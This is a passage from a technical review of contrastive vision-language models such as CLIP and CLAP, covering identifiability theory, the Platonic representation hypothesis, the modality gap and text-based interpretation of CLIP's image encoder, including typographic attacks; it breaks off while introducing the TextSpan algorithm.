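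In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) assume that each photo comes from a hidden vector *z* of length 1, and that these vectors cover the sphere evenly. An unknown function *g* turns each vector into a photo and never maps two different vectors to the same one. The same function produces the matching photo from a second vector $\tilde z$, drawn with probability proportional to $e^{\kappa z\cdot\tilde z}$, so the two vectors tend to point in similar directions, more strongly when $\kappa$ is larger. An encoder that minimises the contrastive loss with an unlimited number of mismatched pairs then recovers *z* up to an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection of the sphere) and a change of scale.

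The proof has three steps. First, with unlimited mismatches, the loss measures how far the model's distribution over possible partners is from the true one. Second, when the two distributions agree, the dot products of the embeddings equal those of the hidden vectors, up to a constant factor. Third, any smooth map of the sphere that preserves all dot products is a rotation or a reflection. In this setting the PMI of two pictures is $\kappa z\cdot\tilde z$ plus a constant, so the second step is the PMI result applied to pictures generated from hidden factors.

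Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with ten hidden factors and a small random network as *g*. A linear formula for predicting the true factors from the embeddings explained 99.4% of the variation, compared with 67% when applied directly to the observations. The figure for the embeddings stayed between 98% and 99.9% with distributions that broke the assumptions. It fell sharply only when the hidden vectors clustered more tightly than the partners did, because mismatched pairs then look just like matched ones.

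Because these theorems leave the rotation undetermined, the learned numbers need not match human concepts. Suppose the first hidden number is colour and the second is shape, and two objects have the values (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives about (−0.14, 0.99) and (0.14, 0.99). The dot product is 0.96 before and after, so the loss is the same for both versions. In the rotated version, both numbers mix colour and shape. The colour direction still exists, but nothing in the training distinguishes it from other directions.

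Some other similarity measures do fix the axes. Zimmermann and colleagues prove this for factors that lie in a box, when the chance that two vectors are partners depends on a suitable distance other than the ordinary straight-line one. A loss that uses the same distance then recovers each factor separately, apart from their order, sign and scale. In tests that met these conditions, the recovered factors had a correlation of about 99% with the true ones. In the remaining tests, the true factors still lay in a box, but the encoder's output was not confined to one. When either the partners or the loss in these tests also followed a bell curve, which rotation leaves unchanged, the correlation fell to between 44% and 60%. Rotation doesn't change cosine similarity either, so the axes in CLIP and CLAP are also arbitrary.

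Captions and photos are generated by different processes, and a different theorem covers this case. In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) give each modality its own generating function and sort the hidden factors into three kinds. Content is identical in both members of a pair. Style carries over imperfectly, as when a caption names a colour only roughly. The remaining factors, such as the background noise in a recording or the phrasing of a sentence, belong to a single modality.

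They prove that encoders that minimise the large-batch form of the loss recover the content as a block, meaning that the output is an invertible function of all the content factors together and depends on nothing else. This guarantee is weaker than recovering the content up to a rotation. For example, the encoder might map two content factors (*u*, *v*) to (*u* + *v*², *v*), which loses no information but no longer represents *u* along a straight direction. The theorem also requires both generating functions to be smooth and invertible, all factors to be continuous, the content to be exactly the same in both modalities, and the embedding to have as many dimensions as there are content factors.

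To test this in a setting more like CLIP's, Daunhawer and colleagues rendered scenes with a single object, such as a cow or a teapot, and generated a sentence for each. Shape and position were content. The object's colour was style, since the sentence named it from a randomly chosen palette. Rotation, spotlight and background colour varied only in the images, and the phrasing, which was one of five types, varied only in the text. After contrastive training, the embeddings encoded shape and position well unless they had fewer than three or four dimensions. With more dimensions, they also encoded the object's colour. They mostly lost the image-only factors at every size.

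The exception was phrasing, which a small network could still predict from the text embeddings with 48% to 80% accuracy, compared with about 20% for guessing among five types. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being a discrete choice, while the theorem assumes continuous factors. Words are always discrete, so this assumption fails for every caption used to train CLIP or CLAP, and their text embeddings are likely to keep some of the wording along with the meaning.

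Neither theorem covers how to find the thousands of overlapping concepts that the linear representation hypothesis posits. To find them, researchers also assume that only a few concepts are active in each input. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states this as a separate hypothesis about how the data arise, and argues that methods which learn dictionaries of concepts rely on it implicitly. This assumption may still not be enough. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out that many different dictionaries can explain the same embeddings, and that sparse autoencoders often learn noticeably different ones when only the random starting values change. They add the assumption that a shared concept is equally strong on average in images and text.

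### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

All of these explanations depend on training with pairs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that representations also become similar without paired training, because neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives and for different modalities are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They reason that images and sentences are projections of the same world, so models that get better at either should end up with similar representations of that world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects.

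Their measure takes a set of captioned images from Wikipedia and finds each image's nearest neighbours according to a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours according to a language model. The score is the average overlap between the two lists. If each list has ten neighbours and the lists share three image-caption pairs, that item scores 0.3. Because the measure never compares an image vector with a text vector, the two models can have different numbers of dimensions. They may also have been trained on different data.

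Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model predicts text, the more it overlaps with vision models, and that the relation is roughly linear. Better vision models also overlap more with language models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak models did. CLIP's image encoders overlapped more with language models than encoders trained without text, but lost some of that overlap after further training to classify ImageNet photos. Training on captions thus seems to align image encoders with language models more than separate training does. Huh and colleagues also cite Ngo and Kim, who found that audio models roughly align with language models after a linear transformation.

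"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different models may come to represent data in similar ways. Fewer solutions work for many tasks than for a few, so general models have less room to differ. Larger models can learn a wider range of functions, which makes that range more likely to include the best solution. Deep networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly, which narrows the choice further. The paper acknowledges that sensors capture different information, which may limit how far models of different modalities can converge. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

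According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Huh and colleagues describe the hypothesized end point as an embedding space whose dot products reproduce the PMI of events in the world. For CLIP, the derivation gives only the PMI of photos and captions in the training data. Captions leave out much of what is in the photos and mention some things more often than they occur.

Critics dispute both the measurements and the hypothesis itself. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only under the nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers don't agree on what the models are supposed to converge to. Gröger and colleagues also challenge the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), they argue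 that some of the measured agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as the space of possible correlations grows. If so, part of the rise in alignment with model size would appear even if the models had nothing in common.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that embeddings from different modalities share structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that a probability distribution over events in the world is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. A variant of the theory could avoid this objection by saying that models converge on a representation *of* that distribution. Huh and colleagues say something close to this, but the paper finds their account of it too vague to assess.

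The objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML* bears more directly on interpretability. Philosophers call it the disjunction problem. If an internal state becomes active for dogs, and also for foxes at dusk, it is unclear what makes it a sometimes mistaken representation of dogs rather than a correct representation of "dog or fox at dusk". Measures based on covariance can't settle this, because they record only what occurs together. The paper recommends studying how models use their representations in tasks. The same doubt applies to any direction in CLIP that someone names "dog" based on the photos that activate it.

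The pairs in CLIP's and CLAP's training data are enough to explain why matches end up close together, whether or not the Platonic representation hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is more relevant to how much structure the separate encoders already share before contrastive training. Microsoft's first CLAP model classified more than half of the ESC-50 clips correctly with both pretrained encoders frozen. That fits the idea of shared structure, but the audio encoder had learned from sound labels that people wrote in words, so language had already shaped it.

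## The modality gap

In CLIP's shared space, two unrelated photos are usually more similar to each other than a photo is to its own caption. Image embeddings occupy one region of the unit sphere and text embeddings another, with a flat boundary between them. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) called this the modality gap and showed it in models that pair text with photos, videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences. CLAP also has a modality gap. Zero-shot classification and search still work because they compare one photo with several captions, which are all on the same side of the boundary.

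### Measuring the gap

The most common measure is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

$$
\Delta=\lVert\bar x-\bar t\rVert
$$

The gap can range from 0 to 2. Liang and colleagues got 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 everyday photos and their human-written captions from the MSCOCO dataset. Squaring the formula gives $\bar x\cdot\bar x+\bar t\cdot\bar t-2\,\bar x\cdot\bar t$. The three products are the average cosine similarities between two random photos, between two random captions, and between a random photo and a random caption. The first two were 0.47 and 0.51. If all these figures come from the same version of CLIP, the third is about 0.15.

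Linear separability is how accurately a linear classifier can tell image embeddings from text embeddings. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, train the classifier on 80% of the embeddings and test it on the rest. An accuracy of 50% means that the two kinds overlap completely, and 100% means that they occupy separate regions.

Other measures compare distances within a modality with distances across modalities. The silhouette coefficient uses an embedding's average distance *a* to the other embeddings in its own modality and its average distance *b* to those in the other modality, and divides *b* − *a* by the larger of the two. If *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 1.2, the coefficient is 0.25. The average over all embeddings is near 0 when the modalities mix and approaches 1 when they are far apart.

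These measures can disagree. Two sets of embeddings can have almost the same mean and still be perfectly separated by a flat boundary, like two sheets of paper a millimetre apart. Fahim and colleagues trained a pair of encoders whose embeddings had a distance of 0.06 between the means and a separability of 100%. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) subtracted each modality's mean from its embeddings, which brings the distance to zero. The two modalities remained distinguishable in 21 of 23 combinations of model and dataset, since two clouds with the same centre can still have different shapes. Halving the length of every vector also halves the distance between the means but leaves separability and the silhouette unchanged.

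### Why a gap can cost nothing

Add the same vector *v* to every text embedding and leave the images alone. The similarity of image *i* and caption *j* changes from $x_i\cdot t_j$ to $x_i\cdot t_j+x_i\cdot v$. In the image-to-text half of the contrastive loss, image *i* stays fixed and the softmax runs over the captions, so the added term is the same everywhere:

$$
\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot(t_i+v)}}{\sum_j e^{s\,x_i\cdot(t_j+v)}}=\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot v}\;e^{s\,x_i\cdot t_i}}{e^{s\,x_i\cdot v}\,\sum_j e^{s\,x_i\cdot t_j}}=\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,x_i\cdot t_j}}
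$$

The offset cancels, whatever *v* is. In the text-to-image half, the caption stays fixed and the softmax runs over the images:

$$
\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot v}\;e^{s\,x_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,x_j\cdot v}\;e^{s\,x_j\cdot t_i}}
$$

Now the added term can vary from image to image. It cancels only if $x_j\cdot v$ is the same for every image, so $v$ must be at right angles to the difference between any two images: $(x_j-x_k)\cdot v=0$. For example, if every image has 0.5 as its third coordinate and $v$ is −0.4 along that coordinate and 0 elsewhere, every similarity in the table falls by 0.2 and no probability changes.

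Adding *v* also changes the length of the text embeddings, which CLIP requires to be 1. If the captions don't vary along *v* either, all their lengths change by the same factor, and rescaling them multiplies every similarity by a constant. Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, write this as a general form of the √0.5 construction in the previous section. The extra coordinate is $\gamma$ for images and $-\gamma$ for texts, and a cosine similarity *c* becomes

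$$
(1-\gamma^2)\,c-\gamma^2
$$

The constant $-\gamma^2$ cancels in both halves of the loss, so the gap only reduces the effective scale from *s* to $s(1-\gamma^2)$, and a larger *s* can compensate. In SigLIP's sigmoid loss, the constant doesn't cancel, but the learned bias can offset it.

Real models come close to this picture. In the five CLIP and SigLIP models that Sharma and Saxena tested, a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the means. The direction is not exactly at right angles to the differences within each modality, which affects attempts to remove it. Yi and colleagues proved that, at a fixed temperature, the loss is lowest when every pair coincides. The derivation shows that a gap can persist during training, but it doesn't explain why training fails to reach that minimum.

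### Cones before training

Liang and colleagues found that an untrained encoder maps almost all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, the embeddings of two random photos have an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Random noise as input also produces a cone, so the data isn't the cause. The effect was small in networks without nonlinear functions between their layers. One such function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which tends to reduce the angle between vectors. It turns (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which point in opposite directions, into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Liang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a random layer followed by a ReLU is likely to increase the cosine similarity of two inputs.

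Each set of random starting weights puts a network's outputs in a different cone. In one experiment, 25 random initialisations of the same network produced 25 separate clusters of outputs. The outputs of a CLIP model's two encoders are therefore separated before training begins.

To find out how much of the final gap comes from the starting distance between the embeddings, they trained two kinds of CLIP model from scratch on MSCOCO, with three runs of each. In the ordinary model, the distance between the mean image and text embeddings grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which cut the starting distance to 0.04. Training increased it to 0.75, or 57% of the gap in the ordinary model. The starting distance clearly affects the size of the final gap, but training produces a large gap even when the embeddings start close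 together.

### Low temperature and mismatched pairs

Next, Liang and colleagues moved a trained CLIP model's embeddings along the line between the two means, an operation called mean-shifting. With $g=\bar x-\bar t$, each image embedding becomes $x-\lambda g$ and each text embedding becomes $t+\lambda g$, and both are then scaled back to length 1. A positive $\lambda$ narrows the gap and a negative one widens it.

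At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest with no shift and rose as the modalities moved together. This effect gradually disappeared at higher temperatures, where closing the gap reduced the loss. Consistent with this, when CLIP was fine-tuned at six fixed temperatures, the gap shrank steadily as the temperature rose and largely closed at 0.1 and 1. The shift test only moved trained embeddings along one line, so it doesn't contradict the proof that the best arrangement has no gap.

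They placed six image-text pairs on a sphere in three-dimensional space and mismatched two of them, so that each image was closer to the other's caption. This reproduced the resistance, which vanished without the mismatch. The formula $s(1-\gamma^2)$ helps explain why. In the earlier temperature example, a wrong caption whose similarity to the image was 0.1 higher than the right one's gave a loss of 10 at a scale of 100. If the encoders can't correct the mistake, they can reduce the loss by shrinking all the differences between similarities. A gap with $\gamma^2=0.5$ halves these differences, and the loss falls to about 5.

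Shi and colleagues had reached a related conclusion in a 2023 workshop paper. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026), they argued from small experiments on a three-dimensional sphere that the loss has conflicting objectives, which leave the optimisation stuck in local minima with a gap.

Yaras and colleagues studied how the gap changes during training. At the start, most pairs are mismatched, so a smaller effective scale lowers the loss, and a wider gap provides one. Once the pairs match, a larger effective scale lowers the loss. Either raising *s* or reducing $\gamma$ can provide this, and training does both at once. But *s* rises quickly and the loss becomes tiny, so further training does little to close the gap. They prove that after training time *t* the gap is still at least of the order of $1/(\log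 t)^2$. For this bound to fall to a quarter of its value at 10,000 steps, training would have to continue to 100 million steps.

The proof assumes that images and texts lie in parallel slices of the space and that every pair matches by a fixed margin throughout. When the group trained a CLIP model for 10,000 steps on 2,048 MSCOCO pairs, the gap followed the predicted curve from step 100 on, even while many pairs were still mismatched.

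### A gap between two image encoders

Fahim and colleagues found that the gap can form even when both encoders process images. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and trained the pair on 2,048 photos, matching each photo with itself. Before training, they shifted the second encoder's embeddings to overlap with the first's. The setup therefore had no difference in modality, no starting gap and no mismatched pairs. After 1,200 passes through the data, the loss was 0.00, and a linear classifier could tell the two encoders' embeddings apart every time. They concluded that the contrastive loss itself creates the gap, and proposed renaming it the "contrastive gap".

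The means of these encoders' embeddings are only 0.06 apart. The experiment shows that the embeddings become separated during training and that a loss of zero can't undo the separation. It doesn't show that the loss alone would produce a gap as large as CLIP's.

The same group trained CLIP with a three-dimensional shared space on 1,000 photos and captions, and the two modalities merged and spread over the sphere. Fahim and colleagues suggest that the gap appears when embeddings use only a small part of a high-dimensional space. This fits the derivation, since an offset needs a direction along which neither modality varies. Reserving one direction would take up a third of the dimensions in a three-dimensional space, but it hardly matters in 512 dimensions.

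Mager and colleagues found a much larger gap between two image encoders. They gave two small networks identical starting weights and trained them at 14 fixed temperatures to match differently distorted versions of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the means ended up 0.75 apart, and a classifier always identified which encoder had produced an embedding. At 0.09, the distance fell to 0.07 and the classifier did no better than chance, and the distance stayed there at higher temperatures. So the loss can create a large gap within one modality, but only at low temperatures. Mager and colleagues attribute this to errors that the encoders can't remove. Rotating, cropping and adding noise to the digits causes many such errors, whereas Fahim and colleagues used identical photos.

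### Uneven information and flat embeddings

Schrodi and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap to an information imbalance, since captions contain less information than photos. Yaras and colleagues take this work to imply that balancing the information in images and captions would reduce the gap. The experiments with two image encoders show that a gap can arise without an imbalance. Imbalance could still widen the gap in CLIP, because a caption that fits hundreds of photos makes some errors unavoidable, and errors at a low temperature push the modalities apart.

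Yi and colleagues disagree with the cone explanation. They prove that when each modality fills a cone, the loss still pulls the centres of the two modalities together, wherever the cones start. In their analysis, a gap remains only if the embeddings have collapsed into fewer dimensions than the space has. If images lie in one flat slice through the centre of the sphere and texts in another, the gap stops shrinking when it reaches the smallest possible angle between the slices. CLIP's embeddings of MSCOCO do occupy two partly overlapping slices, which they estimate share 212 dimensions. Yi and colleagues call dimension collapse the true origin of the gap.

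Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues dispute this in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026). They start simulations with two tight clusters whose points vary equally in all directions, so that nothing has collapsed, and training still leaves a gap. To see why, consider only the forces along the line between the clusters, and suppose that each cluster is already flat in that direction, with a distance *d* between them. A text's own image attracts it, and all the images in the batch repel it in proportion to their softmax probabilities. From the formula for the gradient in Chowers and colleagues, the net pull on text *i* toward the images is proportional to

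$$
\frac{d\,(1-S_i)}{2}
$$

where $S_i$ adds up the probabilities that the images in the batch assign to text *i*. Each image hands out a total probability of 1, so $S_i$ is 1 on average. When every pair matches, it is close to 1 for each text and the pull disappears, however large *d* is.

The loss also flattens the clusters along the gap. Texts closer to the images than the other texts have $S_i$ above 1, so the loss pushes them away, and it pulls the more distant texts closer. Training first removes the variation along the gap, then aligns the pairs in the other directions. This leaves an offset perpendicular to both modalities, which doesn't affect the contrastive loss. The account treats embeddings as points that move freely and ignores the networks that compute them.

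Most of these explanations can be true together. Untrained encoders place the two modalities apart, and the loss doesn't penalise a constant offset. At a low temperature, errors from wrong pairs, vague captions or a weak encoder push the modalities further apart. Once the errors are gone, too little pressure remains to close the gap. The claims of a single cause are harder to reconcile. Yi and colleagues treat flat embeddings as the cause of the gap, while in the simulations of Chowers and colleagues an existing gap makes the embeddings flat. The evidence is strongest for temperature, since raising it closed the gap both in photos and captions and in handwritten digits.

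### Effects of shifting the means

Liang and colleagues found that mean-shifting improved accuracy on all five zero-shot tasks they tried, by 0.07 to 2.35 points, but three tasks did best with a larger gap and two with a smaller one. The gains are inflated because the best of many gap sizes, apparently chosen on the test data, was compared with the unshifted model.

"Mind the Gap" tested how often CLIP gives photos of faces an offensive label, such as "thief" or the name of an animal. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 made these labels less common for every race in the dataset, with the rate for white people falling from 15.7% to 13.7%, and lowered accuracy by 0.08 percentage points. Crime-related labels became more common when the gap was too small, and animal labels became more common when it was too large.

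Yi and colleagues compared three ways of closing the gap in a trained CLIP ViT-B/32, and all three lowered its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 63.34%. Shifting one modality by the difference between the means gave 60.37%. Removing the few dimensions that contribute most to the gap gave 49.50%. Their own method, which keeps only the directions that images and texts share, gave 62.45%. It lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on ImageNet and by 2.6 on CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes), though they describe it as closing the gap without harming performance.

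The results depend on what an operation removes and how the system uses the embeddings. Sharma and Saxena applied four operations to CLIP and SigLIP models and measured three uses. In retrieval, the system finds the caption for a photo or the photo for a caption, and the score is the average share of queries with a right answer among the first 1, 5 or 10 results. In mixed search, photos and captions are ranked together in one list. The score is NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items are near the top of the first ten results.

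| Operation | Classification accuracy | Retrieval | Mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's average position along the gap direction | −2.06 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete each embedding's whole component along that direction | −2.13 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete it and rescale to length 1 | −9.14 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's full mean and rescale | +2.47 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

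(Deleting the directions that a sparse autoencoder uses for only one modality is a further operation, with effects of its own.)

The derivation above predicts the harm to classification. Adding *v* to every class sentence doesn't change the prediction, but adding it to the photo can, because it adds $v\cdot t_c$ to the score of class *c*, and this amount differs between classes. If "frog" beats "dog" by 0.01 and the subtraction lowers "frog" by 0.02 more than "dog", a photo of a frog is classified as a dog. In Sharma and Saxena's tests, subtracting the average position from the photo changed 27% of all predictions. It turned 7.8% from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, which accounts for the loss of about two points.

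Removing the gap direction hurts retrieval because captions vary slightly along it, and the model uses that variation to rank them. Rescaling makes the problem worse because it hides the different amounts of length that captions lose. Sharma and Saxena restored the missing lengths in the score with a correction calculated from the geometry. Average recall had fallen from 0.851 to 0.707, and the correction raised it to 0.844.

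The gap clearly harms search over a mix of images and captions. When the query is a caption, the right answer is a photo, but unmodified embeddings rank other captions first and score 0.0002. Deleting the gap direction raised the score to 0.216, and subtracting the full means raised it to 0.242, while deleting random directions had no effect. The relative gain is large because the starting score is almost zero, and 0.242 is still poor. On a separate benchmark in which some documents contain both an image and text, the same two changes raised the score from 0.454 to 0.661 and 0.689, respectively.

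### Robustness to noise

Chowers and colleagues argue that the gap makes a model's answers more sensitive to noise. The boundary between two class sentences is the flat surface halfway between their embeddings. If noise moves the sentence embeddings slightly, the boundary tilts, and an image far from them is more likely to end up on the other side than one close to them. They prove that, if the gap is at right angles to the differences within each modality, closing it makes nearest-neighbour answers more stable under noise without changing the noise-free answers.

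In real models, the gap vector is only roughly at right angles to the main directions in which texts vary, so they first remove the part that lies along those directions and then shift the texts toward the images by what remains. In tests with random noise on several models, covering both classification and visual question answering, robustness rose steadily as the gap closed, and accuracy without noise stayed the same. Closing the gap reduced the number of answers that changed when the embeddings were rounded to a few levels to save memory. It also improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions with reworded texts, although rewording moves the embeddings in ways that the theorem doesn't cover.

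The benefit depends on comparing embeddings by distance. With plain dot products, shifting all the text embeddings together adds the same amount to every score for a given photo, with or without noise, so it can't make the ranking more stable.

### Closing the gap by training

The alternative is to train the model differently. Yaras and colleagues reduced the gap by controlling the temperature and swapping some embeddings between the modalities during training. This helped retrieval more than classification, while spreading the embeddings more evenly over the sphere did more for classification. Fahim and colleagues added terms to the loss that reward alignment and uniformity, and reported better results on most tasks.

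Mager and colleagues retested this with their method, xNCE, which swaps the image and the text in a fraction of the pairs in each batch. Some cells of the similarity matrix then compare two images or two texts, so a constant offset between the modalities no longer cancels. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on MSCOCO. Recall in the table is the share of queries for which the right item ranked first.

| Fine-tuning method | Distance between means | Recall, photo to caption | Recall, caption to photo | ImageNet zero-shot |
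|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss, temperature starting at 0.01 | 0.88 | 75.8% | 75.5% | 51.9% |
| Contrastive loss, temperature raised to 0.7 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 47.9% | 15.5% |
| Added terms of Fahim and colleagues | 0.12 to 0.15 | 76.3% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| xNCE, 1% of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 75.8% | 75.5% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% of pairs swapped | 0.05 | 75.2% | 75.4% | 46.3% |

A high temperature closes the gap but ruins both retrieval and ImageNet classification. The added terms keep retrieval about level but lower the ImageNet score by eight points, whereas Fahim and colleagues reported an improvement. Swapping 1% of the pairs seems to close most of the gap and raise the ImageNet score by two points. But the comparison is uneven, because Mager and colleagues tried several temperatures and three swapping rates for xNCE and only one starting temperature, 0.01, for the ordinary loss.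 All of these ImageNet scores are low for CLIP. The smaller ViT-B/32 model tested by Yi and colleagues scored 63.34% without any fine-tuning, so training on MSCOCO had probably damaged the models that Mager and colleagues compared.

In *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026) constrain the shared space to a simplex, the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, like probabilities. They freeze the pretrained encoders and train a small network on top, whose output goes through a softmax. The distance between two embeddings is half the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates, so (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) are 0.1 apart. Gupta and colleagues argue that the simplex leaves less freedom for an offset between the modalities, because both have to divide the same total among the same coordinates.

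On MSCOCO, with the image-text model FLAVA, the distance between the image and text means was 0.647 after a single trained layer without the softmax and 0.021 with it. Part of this drop comes from a change of scale, because distances between lists of probabilities are often smaller than distances on the sphere. Gupta and colleagues therefore also divide the distance by the spread within each modality, and this normalized distance fell only from 0.732 to 0.475.

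The versions with a softmax found photos and captions better than the frozen FLAVA model, but so did the versions without one. The gain over FLAVA therefore comes from the added training, and closing the gap added nothing measurable. On both photo datasets, every softmax version did slightly worse than its counterpart. For the single layer on MSCOCO, NDCG@10 fell from 0.711 to 0.691 for finding photos and from 0.644 to 0.593 for finding captions. The softmax versions also differed in other settings, so the shape of the space may not be the only reason for the drop.

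## Reading the parts of CLIP's image encoder with text

Researchers can use CLIP's text embeddings to label internal parts of the image encoder, as well as directions in the final embedding. A part's contribution to the embedding is a vector in the shared space, so they can label the part with the sentences whose embeddings best match that vector.

### Multimodal neurons

A neuron in an artificial network is one of the numbers that a layer computes from its input. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer in four CLIP models and found that its neurons were unusually abstract. One neuron responded to photos of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in a comic, and to a picture of the word "spider". Another responded to yellow things and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". They called such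 neurons multimodal, after neurons in the human brain that respond to photos and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

For each neuron, they looked at the photos that activated it most, artificial images optimised to activate it, and English words rendered as pictures. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76% to have one clear meaning and 18% to be polysemantic, which means having several unrelated meanings. They could not interpret the remaining 6%. One polysemantic neuron in CLIP responded to both actors and velociraptors.

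A neuron's strongest activations can give a misleading picture of what it does. For one neuron, researchers labelled over 400 images by hand without knowing how much each had activated it. The strong activations were responses to flags, country names and other national symbols of West and East African countries. The medium ones, which are much more common, were mostly responses to people's apparent ethnicity.

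Single neurons don't cover everything that CLIP can recognise. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary published alongside the paper, reports that CLIP often recognises photos of San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no obvious combination of neurons for it. They did find combinations for emotions, by calculating which image neurons raised the match with sentences such as "I feel jealous". Jealousy combined a "success" neuron with a "grumpy" neuron, and boredom combined "relaxed" with "grumpy". To check this, they artificially raised the main neuron's activation while the model processed a blank image, and the score for the emotion word went up.

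Multimodal neurons also explain why writing text on a photo can make CLIP misclassify it. If a neuron responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs, writing dollar signs on a photo of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. They wrote a word eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photos and counted how often CLIP's top label changed to the intended wrong one. CLIP labeled 74.2% of the photos correctly without the text.

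| Text on the photo | Wrong label | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Neurons of this kind don't depend on contrastive training. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports them in a language model trained only on text and then given images as input. Changing these neurons' activations removed concepts from the model's captions.

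### The embedding as a sum

Connecting a ResNet's neurons to text requires an approximation, because the last step before the embedding isn't linear. A Vision Transformer is easier to decompose. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) showed that its embedding is a sum in which each term comes from a known part of the network and a known location in the image.

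The encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector. It adds one more vector, the class token, whose final value becomes the embedding. Each layer has an attention part, in which the vectors exchange information, and an MLP, a small network that processes every vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vectors they received. The final class token is therefore its starting value plus everything the layers added to it.

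The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. To update the class token, a head gives every vector a weight, with all weights adding up to 1, multiplies each vector by a learned matrix, and takes the weighted sum. A last matrix *P* maps the class token to the shared space. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the embedding before scaling to length 1 is

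$$
m = P z^{0}+\sum_{l}P\,\mathrm{MLP}^{l}+\sum_{l,h,i}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}
$$

The sums run over all layers *l*, heads *h* and patches *i*, with the class token counted as patch 0. The starting value of the class token is $z^0$, $\mathrm{MLP}^l$ is what the MLP in layer *l* adds to it, $z_i^{l-1}$ is the vector for patch *i* before layer *l*, and $\alpha$ and *W* are the head's weight and matrix. The term $c_{i,l,h}$ is what head *h* in layer *l* contributes from patch *i*. Adding up these terms for one head or one patch gives the total contribution of that head or patch.

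Suppose a photo of a dog on a beach has a dot product of 0.27 with the sentence "A photo of a dog." (The numbers are invented.) If the contributions of three heads have dot products of 0.11, 0.07 and −0.02 with the sentence, those of the rest of the encoder must add up to the remaining 0.11.

The network's layer normalisation is not linear, because it subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Gandelsman and colleagues record both numbers as the network processes a photo and treat them as constants. The sum of the parts is then exact for that photo, though the constants depend on all the parts together.

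Mean-ablation tests which terms matter by replacing them with their average over ImageNet photos. This removes what a term contributes about the individual photo and keeps what it adds to every photo. Replacing the terms of all MLPs at once lowered the zero-shot accuracy of a ViT-L/14 from 75.25% to 74.12%, and that of a larger and a smaller model by 1.7 and 3.2 points. Replacing the terms of every attention layer except the last four also had little effect, but replacing the last four as well reduced accuracy drastically. The test measures only direct contributions to the embedding. The early layers contribute almost nothing useful directly, but they still do most of the processing that the late heads depend on.

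### TextSpan

In ViT-L/14, the last four layers have 64 heads. To label them, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan, which looks for the set *T* of sentences that explains as much as possible of the variation in a head's output:

$$
V(T)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_T(c_k-\bar c)\big\rVert^2
$$

The vectors $c_1,\dots,c_K$ are the head's contributions to *K* photos, $\bar c$ is their average, and $\mathrm{Proj}_T$ keeps only the part of a vector that the sentence embeddings in *T* can build. Since no formula gives the best set, the algorithm picks the sentences one at a time:

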